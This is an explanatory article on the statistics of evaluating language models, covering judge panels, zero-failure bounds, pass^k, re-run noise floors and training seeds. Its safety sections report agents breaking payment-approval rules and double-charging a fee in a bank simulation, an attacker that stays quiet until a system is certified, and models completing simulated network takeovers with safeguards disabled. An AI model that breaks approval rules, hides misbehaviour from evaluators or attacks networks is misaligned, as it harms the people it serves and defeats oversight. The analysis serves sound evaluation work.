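In the earlier example, the five wordings had p-values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.01 and 0.03. The p-value for "above 80 under at least four of the five" is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, for "at least three" it is 3 × 0.004 = 0.012, and for "at least two" it is 4 × 0.002 = 0.008. The evaluator can test these claims in order, from the fewest wordings to the most, and stop at the first failure to get a lower bound on the number of good wordings. The bound is five at the 5% level and two at the 1% level. This is more informative than a bare "not certified", although it doesn't identify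 the wordings that fail.

### Unanimity and majority in proof grading

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) compared rules for combining the verdicts of three inexpensive open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. The models graded proofs of olympiad problems against a reference solution. Human experts had graded the same proofs from 0 to 7, with 6 or more counting as a pass. While exploring the data, Grayzel noticed that unanimity did better, predicted that it would outperform the other rules, and then tested this on 600 proofs not used in the exploration.

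| Rule | Precision | Recall | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges | 86.1% | 78.3% | 28 of 379 | 48 of 221 |
| Majority | 77.6% | 92.3% | 59 of 379 | 17 of 221 |

Precision is the share of proofs passed by the rule that the humans also passed, and recall is the share of proofs passed by the humans that the rule also passed. The counts are calculated from those percentages. The prediction was wrong, since both rules made 76 errors. Unanimity passed 31 fewer bad proofs and rejected 31 more good ones, so on this sample it is the better rule exactly when passing a bad proof does more harm than rejecting a good one.

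The exchange was less even on ProofBench, a separate set of 435 graded proofs. Unanimity again had higher precision than the majority rule (88.7% against 78.6%), but its recall was much lower (58.5% against 81.9%). It prevented 14 false passes but rejected 22 more good proofs, so it is justified only if a false pass is at least about 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting a good proof. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused most of the loss in recall, because it rejected many good proofs on this set and a single rejection fails a proof under unanimity.

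A lenient judge adds nothing to a unanimous panel if it passes everything the other judges all pass. Gemma-4-31B did this on the 600 held-out proofs, so requiring all three judges to pass a proof gave the same results as requiring only the other two.

Grayzel also applied both rules to three runs of a single judge, on a sample of about 200 proofs. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the humans 85.1% of the time on average in single runs, 84.7% with a majority of three runs and 88.8% when all three had to pass. Gemma-4-31B gained similarly from unanimity. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better with the majority, at 90.1% against 89.5% with unanimity. Requiring unanimity helps when a judge tends to pass too much, because it can only turn passes into fails. An evaluator should find out which way a judge errs before choosing the rule.

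### Ten re-runs or a second judge

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested whether 15 expected orderings of models, such as a vendor's larger model beating its smaller one, held under repeated grading. Up to four judges graded the same answers ten times each at temperature 0. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, 12 of the 15 held in all ten re-runs. Only 8 held in every re-run by every judge that graded them.

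Only one of the three orderings that failed with Gemini failed because of noise between re-runs. In the other two, every judge consistently preferred the opposite model, though a difference in answer length may explain the preference in one of them. In the noisy case, Llama 4 Maverick beat Llama 3.3 70B in six of ten re-runs, with average win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%. If Ayyagari had required a majority of Gemini's re-runs instead of all ten, 13 orderings would have held instead of 12.

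Adding the other judges removed four more orderings. In three, the judges disagreed about the winner, and in the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the expected order in nine of ten re-runs. Across all the judges, 10 orderings held in a majority of re-runs, compared with 8 under the strict rule. The strict count therefore mixes real disagreement with noise. An ordering with a 90% chance of holding in each independent re-run has only a 35% chance of holding in all ten.

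Re-running one judge also can't reveal its bias. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank itself above Qwen3-235B, and it did so in all ten re-runs, while all three Claude judges preferred Qwen. Ayyagari suggests self-preference as one explanation, but some answers were cut off at a length limit, and the judges may have treated those differently. The FDA values trials with different designs for a similar reason, since they are less likely to share a hidden flaw. The judge results don't give a false-positive rate, because the 15 orderings were expectations, not established facts.

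### When pooling and unanimity agree

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports both a pooled confidence bound and whether every training seed passes by its own bound, for each of two experiments. In the first, Moon trained a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer a question only when its chance of being right exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt. In the second, Moon trained it to state its confidence more accurately. Each experiment used three seeds.

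The pooled test and the every-seed rule give the same verdict in all 23 conditions with results from three seeds, with 16 passing both and 7 failing both. But this is weak evidence that the rules are interchangeable, because the seeds gave similar results and most of those were far from the pass mark. In one condition, Moon checked that training hadn't lowered the model's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. The pooled estimate was a gain of 1.5 points with a lower bound of +0.1, and the three seeds had lower bounds of +0.8, −0.9 and +0.5. All of these are above −2, so the condition passes under both rules. If the claim had been that accuracy improved, it would have passed the pooled test but failed the every-seed rule.

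Pooling the three runs also improved precision less here than one might expect. For several conditions, the pooled bound is about as far below its estimate as each seed's own bound is, because all the seeds answered the same questions and share that item noise. The pooled bound must also account for differences between seeds, which are hard to estimate from only three. Moon warns that this may make the approximation behind the bound too lenient.

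### Why correlated judges count as fewer than k

If Grayzel's three judges made independent mistakes, all three would almost never pass the same bad proof. On the held-out proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed about 9% of the bad ones, GPT-OSS-120B 19% and Gemma-4-31B 29%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.5%, or about 2 of the 379 bad proofs, but all three judges passed the same 28. Some proofs are hard to judge, and the grading format made this worse. The judges' instructions allowed only scores of 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a proof that deserved a 4 or 5 had to be scored 1 or 6, and a 6 is a pass. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, all three judges passed 45 bad proofs, 32 of which had a human grade of 4 or 5.

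A common summary of this dependence is the effective number of judges, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. It is the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally precise. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so a panel of any size with that correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

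*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, making them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds, so choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. This effective number of judges describes the precision of an average and is only a rough guide to how often a unanimous panel is wrong. Where human labels exist, counting the unanimous errors directly is safer, as with the 28 proofs.

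Correlation also affects pooled tests. If an evaluator treats the ten judges' votes on every item as separate observations, the test understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85, so its confidence intervals are about 40% too narrow. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares this test with one that counts each item once, however many judges voted on it. In some of the resampled panels, only the test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference.

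## What can a few runs without a failure show about reliability and safety?

A system that passes all five of its independent runs could still have a true pass rate of only 55%. With 95% confidence, an evaluator can rule out every pass rate q that would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The chance of passing all k independent runs is q^k, so the lower bound on the pass rate is 0.05^(1/k).

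| Runs, all passed | 95% lower bound on the pass rate | Upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

Showing a pass rate of at least 95% takes 59 runs without a failure, and showing 99% takes 299. The last column is the rule of three, a shortcut for the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs. It works because a system with a small failure rate p passes n runs in a row with probability close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed zero mortality in their series of operations. They credit it to Hanley and give it for n above 30. With fewer runs it overstates the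 bound, which reaches 100% at three runs.

If the system's true success rate is at the lower bound, it has a 5% chance of repeating its record. So after five clean runs, the evaluator can't rule out that the system would fail at least once in 95% of further sets of five.

### A bound is not an estimate

The 55% is the lowest pass rate compatible with the record, not the most likely one. After five passes, an evaluator who began by treating all pass rates as equally likely would give the sixth run a 6/7 chance of passing, or about 86%. Another common neutral starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives 92%. The implied failure rates are 14% and 8%, so with five runs the starting assumption strongly affects the estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends that analysts include what they already know in the starting assumption. It also warns that a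 deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in a later calculation.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same criticism of combining probabilities, because multiplying lower bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose a task has two independent steps, and each step passes ten separate tests. Each step then has a 95% lower bound of 74%, and multiplying the two bounds gives 55% for the whole task. But if the task's true pass rate were 55%, all 20 tests would pass only 0.25% of the time, well below the 5% used to set a 95% bound. The chance that all 20 tests pass is the task's pass rate to the tenth power, so the correct 95% lower bound for the whole task is 74%.

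### Rare failures

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of giving none in 299 prompts. Requiring zero harmful answers in 299 prompts therefore limits false clearances, but it also fails most acceptable models. If the evaluator considers a rate of 0.5% acceptable, a model at exactly that rate passes only 22% of the time.

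The model with a 0.5% failure rate is about 4.5 times as likely as the one with a 1% rate to pass all 299 prompts. Kaur calculates that the evaluator needs 458 prompts without a failure to shift the odds between the two tenfold. For rarer harms, a run of passes provides very little evidence. Passing all 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench safety benchmark, shifts the odds between rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3.

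Adding prompts is an inefficient way to test for rare harm. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign, a deliberate effort to make a model misbehave, that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails once, the evaluator learns about as much as from 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful response, at a harm rate of 0.1%. The percentages are hypothetical, but the failure is informative only because they differ. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would not help the evaluator tell them apart.

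These bounds are too optimistic if the runs share errors, and they assume that the system behaves the same way after the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) simulated an attacker who leaves a robot-control system alone until the evaluator certifies it and then interferes. After certification, the system ordered robots to move closer together than the study's threshold allowed in 34 of 36 episodes. More clean runs before certification would not have revealed this attacker, so the evaluator would have had to keep monitoring the system afterward.

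### The probability that all k attempts succeed

Agent benchmarks often report reliability as pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents working with simulated shop and airline customers. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where a developer can generate several solutions and use tests to find one that works, but a customer asking for a refund can't choose among several attempts.

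On the shop tasks, gpt-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, and its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If its chance of success were 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was higher because its successes were concentrated in tasks that it solved almost every time.

To estimate pass^k for one task, Yao and colleagues run n attempts, count c successes and calculate C(c, k)/C(n, k). This is the fraction of possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten attempts, only one of the 45 possible sets of eight contains only successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power instead gives 0.8⁸ = 16.8%.

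| Successes in ten attempts | C(c, 8)/C(10, 8) | Success rate to the eighth power |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 9 | 20% | 43% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The first estimator is unbiased. If the true success rate is 80%, its average over many evaluations is the correct value, 16.8%. But it gives 0% in about a third of those evaluations and 100% in about a ninth. The power formula's estimates never jump so sharply, but they average 29%, which is much too high.

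Neither estimator can determine a single task's true pass^8 from ten attempts. If eight succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 44% to 97%, so the interval for pass^8 runs from 0.2% to 82%. Averaging over many tasks helps the unbiased estimator, whose errors partly cancel, much more than the power formula, whose upward bias remains.

### Repeated attempts at banking and business tasks

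Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested four recent models on simulated bank work, such as reconciling accounts and paying suppliers. There were 25 tasks that the agent had to complete from a single instruction and 25 that involved a conversation with a simulated bank employee. Each model attempted each task eight times. These are the results for the conversational tasks, where success means meeting every requirement:

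| Model | Single attempt | At least one of eight (pass@8) | All eight (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |

Grok 4.7 ranks first if one success in eight attempts is enough and last if all eight must succeed, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rankings are the reverse. On the single-instruction tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest success rate, 55%, and the highest pass^8, 32%. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 38.5% of attempts on those tasks but completed no task all eight times.

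With 25 tasks, though, a pass^8 of 20% is only five tasks, and 8% is two. Rupawalla found that even the differences in models' average scores on the conversational tasks were inconclusive. If a model completes a task eight times out of eight, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate on that task is at least 69%, which few banks would consider reliable.

A single success can also hide a model's usual behaviour. One task required charging a fee to a customer's account, and Claude Opus 5.5 charged it twice in five of its eight attempts. Pass@8 still counts the task as solved because the model met every requirement in two attempts.

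In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla audited nine tasks in which the agent needed approval before moving money. Grok 4.7 broke the approval rules in none of the 67 attempts in which it made a payment, while the other three models broke them in 18 to 27% of such attempts. The rule of three puts Grok's violation rate below about 4.5%, but only if the 67 attempts were independent. If repeated attempts at a task gave no new information, there would be only nine observations, and the upper bound would be 28%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between.

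Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, which makes the averages much steadier than a few runs would. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of single attempts but completed only 17.6% of the tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time. A company choosing among these models for unsupervised work should care much more about how many tasks a model completes every time than about how many it completes at least once.

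### Safety claims and capability claims

Requiring every run to pass is cautious only when a pass is the safe outcome. If the claim is "the system is safe", the rule makes evaluators less likely to clear an unsafe system. But if the claim is "the system has this dangerous capability", a pass is a successful attack, and an evaluator who requires every attack to succeed will miss most of the danger.

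AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* provides a real case. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. If its true success rate is 30%, the verdict depends almost entirely on the rule:

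| Attempts | All succeed | Most succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 22% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 16% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 5% | 97% |

More attempts make the capability harder to see under the first two rules and easier to see under the last. The 30% is uncertain, since three successes in ten are compatible with rates from about 7% to 65%. But the three successes already prove the capability, whatever the exact rate, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

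When a single success is enough to count, a grading error can produce a false result. If a grader wrongly marks 2% of failed attacks as successful, a model with no ability has an 18% chance of at least one apparent success in ten attempts. The evaluator can catch such errors by checking the log of the successful run. Requiring the model to succeed again would test its reliability, not whether it can succeed at all.

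Showing that a capability is absent takes far more than a few attempts. After ten failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten new attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that ten new attempts have at most a 10% chance of producing a success, the evaluator needs 285 failures in a row.

Even then, the result covers only one version of the model under the tested conditions. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and expected a larger budget to improve performance. In April, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower. AISI reported that by May a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the 32-step attack in 6 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on the 32-step attack could easily be luck (one-sided p ≈ 0.18), but the first success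 on Cooling Tower showed that the newer version could complete that attack, which the April tests had not shown for the earlier one.

AISI's December 2026 results also support a claim about reliability. Its harder test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. One success would have shown that the model can break in, and twelve give a lower bound of about 78% on its success rate. Raising that bound to 95% would take 47 more successes, which would cost about $7,900 at the median of $168 per run.

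Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in "every completed run". Leaving out unfinished runs doesn't weaken the claim that the model can break in, but it overstates how reliably the model does so, because a run that exhausts its time or budget should usually count as a failure.

AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). That reasonably describes what the models can do, but not how often they would succeed elsewhere. Help Net Security notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that the network was undefended and that a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise said that the results don't prove AI can reliably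 compromise any hardened organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

Majority votes can mislead in safety tests too. *The Instability of Safety* compared verdicts from small samples of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to each prompt with the majority verdict over 20 answers. Verdicts from one answer differed from that majority for about 7.5% of prompts, and verdicts from three differed for about 5%, so the paper recommends at least three. This is good advice for finding out what the model usually does, but a prompt with 11 refusals and 9 harmful answers counts as a refusal even though anyone who asks twice has a good chance of getting a harmful answer. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, three samples will all be refusals 73% of the time, and the evaluator needs 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it comply.

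### Safety floors in a 2026 framework

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a certificate for AI agents in finance that works partly like a strict minimum. The evaluator sets minimum acceptable results, called floors, before the runs begin. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no certificate, however good its average performance. The certificate also rates the evidence for four parts of the claim, such as how much the agent does without approval and which actions it may take. The overall rating is the lowest of the four.

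The draft calls for repeated runs, with more where results vary or mistakes are costly, but leaves the number to each test plan. An agent that makes no unauthorised payment in five runs could still make one in up to 45% of runs, while 299 clean runs would lower that limit to 1%. If the certificate states only that the agent passed its floors, the bank can't tell which limit applies.

For platforms on which staff build many agents, the claim is that no agent can exceed a stated limit, and a single counterexample would refute it. Hsu and colleagues want software to enforce the limit, and they use adversarial tests to look for ways around it instead of relying on counts of clean runs. That is the better approach wherever software can block the harmful action, since no practical number of clean runs could show that the action never happens.

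## How is a re-roll noise floor measured?

The re-roll noise floor is how far an evaluation's score moves by chance, and evaluators measure it by repeating the evaluation unchanged. They can report it as the standard deviation (SD) of the run scores or as the SD of the difference between two re-rolls. The SD of the difference is the one to use when comparing two models or two prompts, because both scores are noisy.

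### The procedure

1. Fix the condition. The evaluator records the model version, prompt, items, settings, surrounding software and grader, and changes none of them. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* froze its list of 150 items before the first run and stopped an experiment if the provider began serving a different model.
2. Repeat the whole pipeline, from generating the answers to computing the final score. If a technical failure leaves an item without a score in one run, the evaluator drops that item from every run, so that all the scores cover the same items.
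3. Compute the SD of the run scores.
4. Compare the re-rolls with each other, item by item, and compute the SD of the differences.

The five scores 84, 82, 79, 83 and 85 have an SD of 2.30. The ten possible pairs differ by 1 to 6 points, and the root mean square of those differences is 3.26, or √2 times the SD. The ratio is always √2 when the evaluator uses every pair of total scores, so the fourth step is redundant if it compares only totals. Comparing the runs item by item adds information because it also shows how many answers changed without changing the total.

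If the grader marks each item right or wrong, each item contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the difference between two re-rolls. Gains and losses balance on average because both runs use the same setup. If items also change independently, the variance of the difference equals the expected number of changed grades, so the SD is about the square root of the number observed. For example, if 16 grades change between two runs of 100 items, the SD of the difference is about 4 points, even if both runs have the same total.

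### Changed answers and changed totals

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, studied how much a company gains by sending each question to the model best suited to it. Fourteen models answered the same 294 questions twice, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Of the 4,116 results, 221 (5.37%) changed between the two runs. But 115 went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right, so the total number of correct answers fell by only nine. The table shows five of the models, with the last column calculated from the changed answers.

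| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in total | Expected SD of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 | 16 | 0 | 5.7 items |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 12 | −4 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7 | 16 | +9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4 | 7 | +3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 14 models, the root mean square of the changes in total score was 4.2 items. The average model changed about 16 answers, so the square-root rule predicts 4.0. The observed 4.2 items correspond to an SD of about 1.4 percentage points for the difference between two total scores, roughly a quarter of the 5.37% flip rate. Lee uses the flip rate as one reference for judging differences in accuracy, while noting that the two have different denominators. The flip rate is a much stricter reference than the changes in total score justify.

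The floor also depends on the task. Every model answered 42 coding questions and 42 mathematics questions, but coding accounted for 73 of the 221 changes and mathematics for only one. The flip rate was 12.4% for coding and 0.2% for mathematics. An evaluator who wants to certify a coding score therefore needs a floor measured on coding questions.

### What to repeat for which claim

The evaluator has to repeat every step whose randomness could affect the claim.

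| Claim | Repeat | Keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| These saved answers deserve this grade | Grading | The answers |
| This model scores above 80 on these items | Generation and grading | The trained model |
| This training method raises the score | Training with a new seed, generation and grading | The training recipe and data |

Repeating only part of the evaluation makes the noise floor too low. For example, re-grading saved answers misses the variation that comes from generating new ones, though it still helps identify where the noise comes from. If full re-runs have a standard deviation of 2.3 points and re-grading alone has one of 1.5, generation accounts for about √(2.3² − 1.5²), or 1.7 points, provided that the two sources are independent.

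Grading can be a large part of the noise. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a judge that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0. In another evaluation in the same paper, identical retrieved documents received answer-relevance scores of 0.49 and 0.41. Even a grader that only runs tests can vary. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) used the website LeetCode to check solutions from repeated runs on programming problems. In about 7.3% of the runs, LeetCode judged the program too slow, a verdict that can differ between two submissions of identical code.

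A training curve, which plots benchmark scores as training proceeds, is not enough to measure the re-roll noise floor. Wang warns that the jitter in such a curve shows only prediction noise, because the model answers the same questions each time. All the points also come from one training run, so they can't show how a new seed would change the scores.

The timing of the repeats also matters, because ten runs in one afternoon miss any change the provider makes the following week. To compare this month's score with one from the spring, the evaluator should spread the repeats over a similar period or re-run the old condition alongside the new one.

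### How uncertain a floor from a few runs is

An SD estimated from a handful of runs is very noisy. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the sum of their squared deviations from their mean, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of runs. With three runs, this ratio lies between 0.051 and 7.38 in 95% of cases. The 95% interval for the true SD is therefore √(2/7.38) = 0.52 to √(2/0.051) = 6.3 times the estimate.

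| Runs | 95% interval for the true SD, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |

For the five scores with an SD of 2.30, the true SD could be anywhere from 1.4 to 6.6 points. Underestimating the SD is the dangerous error, because it makes ordinary noise look like a real effect. The estimate is less than half the true SD 22% of the time with three runs, but only about 1% of the time with ten.

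The range between the best and worst runs is a worse measure of the floor than the SD, because the range tends to grow with the number of runs. With normally distributed noise, the expected range is 1.7 SDs for three runs and 3.1 SDs for ten.

Lee acknowledges basing each reference in the routing study, including the 5.37%, on a single pair of runs, "two runs rather than two hundred", and choosing the references after seeing the results. Two total scores per model would be almost useless for estimating noise. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, had the same total both times, which gives an estimated SD of zero, although 32 of its 294 answers changed. The item-level counts are far more informative, and 221 changes are enough to estimate the flip rate between those two runs fairly precisely. But they can't show whether a third run on another day would have differed more.

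This is why a small pilot can be worthwhile despite the first rows of the table. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* recommends two or three runs to estimate how much of the variance lies between problems and how much between runs. For confidence intervals, it recommends resampling problems together with all their runs.

A pilot also needs enough items, because at temperature 0 the floor may come from a few borderline ones. In *Noise Floor Audit*, only three of the 150 items changed their result in ten runs of Llama 3.3 70B. The standard deviation of the difference between re-runs ranged from 0 to 5.9 points across random subsets of 25 items. It still ranged from 0 to 2.4 points across samples of 150, so ten runs didn't estimate the floor precisely.

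### Pooling the floor across conditions

An evaluator who tests several models or prompts can combine their variances to get a steadier estimate. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models count objects in 1,586 images that invite a wrong answer, such as six bottles in packaging printed with "24". Each model answered a neutral question, the same question with a hint about how to count, and a longer question that needed the count for a practical purpose. Each of the 18 combinations of model and question type had three runs.

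With equal numbers of runs, the pooled variance is the average of the separate variances. Its square root, the pooled SD, is 0.70 points. Each set of three runs contributes two degrees of freedom, 36 in total, so the 95% interval for the true SD is about 0.57 to 0.91 points. With the same estimate from a single combination, the interval would be 0.36 to 4.4 points. Zhang and colleagues multiply the pooled SD by 1.96√2 to get a minimum gap of 1.93 points between two single runs.

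Pooling assumes that every combination has the same true SD. The 18 estimates ranged from 0.04 points for GPT-6 Astra on the longer questions to 1.26 for Kimi K3 on the neutral ones, a factor of about 30. However, SDs estimated from only three runs vary widely by chance. If the true SD were 0.70 everywhere, the largest of 18 estimates would typically be about 1.27 and the smallest about 0.14. Only the smallest estimate is surprising, and a set of 18 would still include one that low about 6% of the time.

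A compromise is to pool each model's three kinds of question but keep the models separate. These values are calculated from the published SDs:

| Model | Pooled SD (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.92 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.57 | 0.37 to 1.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.61 | 0.39 to 1.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.39 to 1.35 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.71 | 0.46 to 1.56 |
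| Kimi K3 | 1.09 | 0.70 to 2.39 |

All six intervals include 0.8, so the models may be equally noisy. They may also differ by a factor of two or more, in which case the pooled floor is too low for Kimi K3 and too high for GPT-6 Astra. Using Kimi K3's own SD would raise its minimum gap from 1.93 to about 3.0 points. That is safer for a claim about Kimi K3 alone, although its SD is estimated from only six degrees of freedom.

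### Is wording noise much larger than re-run noise?

*Noise Floor Audit*, from August 2026, concludes that changing the wording of a prompt produces 11 to 58 times as much variation as re-running it. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 150 tasks that require calling the right software functions with the right arguments. Each model ran ten times at temperature 0 with the original prompts, and five times with each of four variants. One variant removed extra spaces, one put labels around the request, and two added a general instruction about using the tools.

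The headline ratios of 11 to 58 compare different quantities. The re-run SDs of 0.28, 0.91 and 1.1 points are for differences between total scores on 150 items. The wording SDs, with medians of 16, 10 and 19 points, are for differences on single items, where the result can only be −1, 0 or +1. Averaging over 150 independent items divides an SD by √150, or about 12, so most of the reported gap would appear even if rewording and re-running had the same effect. The paper's appendix notes that SDs at the two levels are not directly comparable.

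The appendix also gives re-run standard deviations for single items, which allow a like-for-like comparison. For the two Llama models, the re-run column combines two published figures.

| Model | Published ratio | Re-run SD, single items | Wording SD, single items | Like-for-like ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 3.7 points | 16 points | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
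| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 11 | 19 | 1.7 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, two wordings disagreed about as often as two re-runs of one wording. Average accuracy showed a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy had an SD of 0.8 points across the four variants, about four times the SD across its re-runs. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the two SDs were similar (0.9 and 0.8), and for Llama 3.3 70B, the four averages were almost identical.

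The paper advises evaluators to spend their budget on rewording prompts rather than on more re-runs. The corrected figures, which cover only four mild variants, support this for the small Llama model but not for the larger one. In *DecoyCount*, replacing "are there" with "are visible" raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 32.9% to 39.6% in a single run, a gain of about seven times the pooled SD of a difference between two re-rolls. Zhang and colleagues point out that "visible" may change which objects a person would count, so this may not be a true paraphrase. Evaluators can't assume a fixed ratio between rewording noise and re-roll noise, so they have to measure both on the same scale.

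### Repeating the training

Training can add more noise than all the later steps. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained existing models to reason in Greek and compared training data and recipes. They then trained one version of a Qwen model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the newly added weights and the order of the training examples. They used the same benchmark each time, and each model always output the most likely next token.

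| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 words |

The average scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. Every effect of data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured was smaller than this range, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written. Re-running one of the trained models would not have revealed the problem, because the largest differences arose during training.

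The reported sampling error from the choice of 1,000 test items is ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, as such figures usually are, the matching margin for the seed is 1.96 times the seed SD of 4.4, or about 8.6 points. The comparison holds up reasonably well despite the tiny sample of seeds. The 95% interval for the seed SD runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and even the lower end gives a margin of 4.5 points, which is above 3.4.

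But the interval is far too wide for planning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per recipe. The number needed could range from three, if the true SD is at the lower end of the interval, to about 400 if it is at the upper end. The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but two of the three scores are nearly equal and the other is far lower. Training may occasionally fail outright instead of varying smoothly, and three runs are too few to tell which is happening.

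The floor differs between measures of the same models. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek and at similar length, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. An evaluator who reports several measures therefore needs a floor for each. The 7.7-point range comes from one recipe on one model, so applying it to the other models in the study assumes that they vary by a similar amount.

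### Re-running a judge

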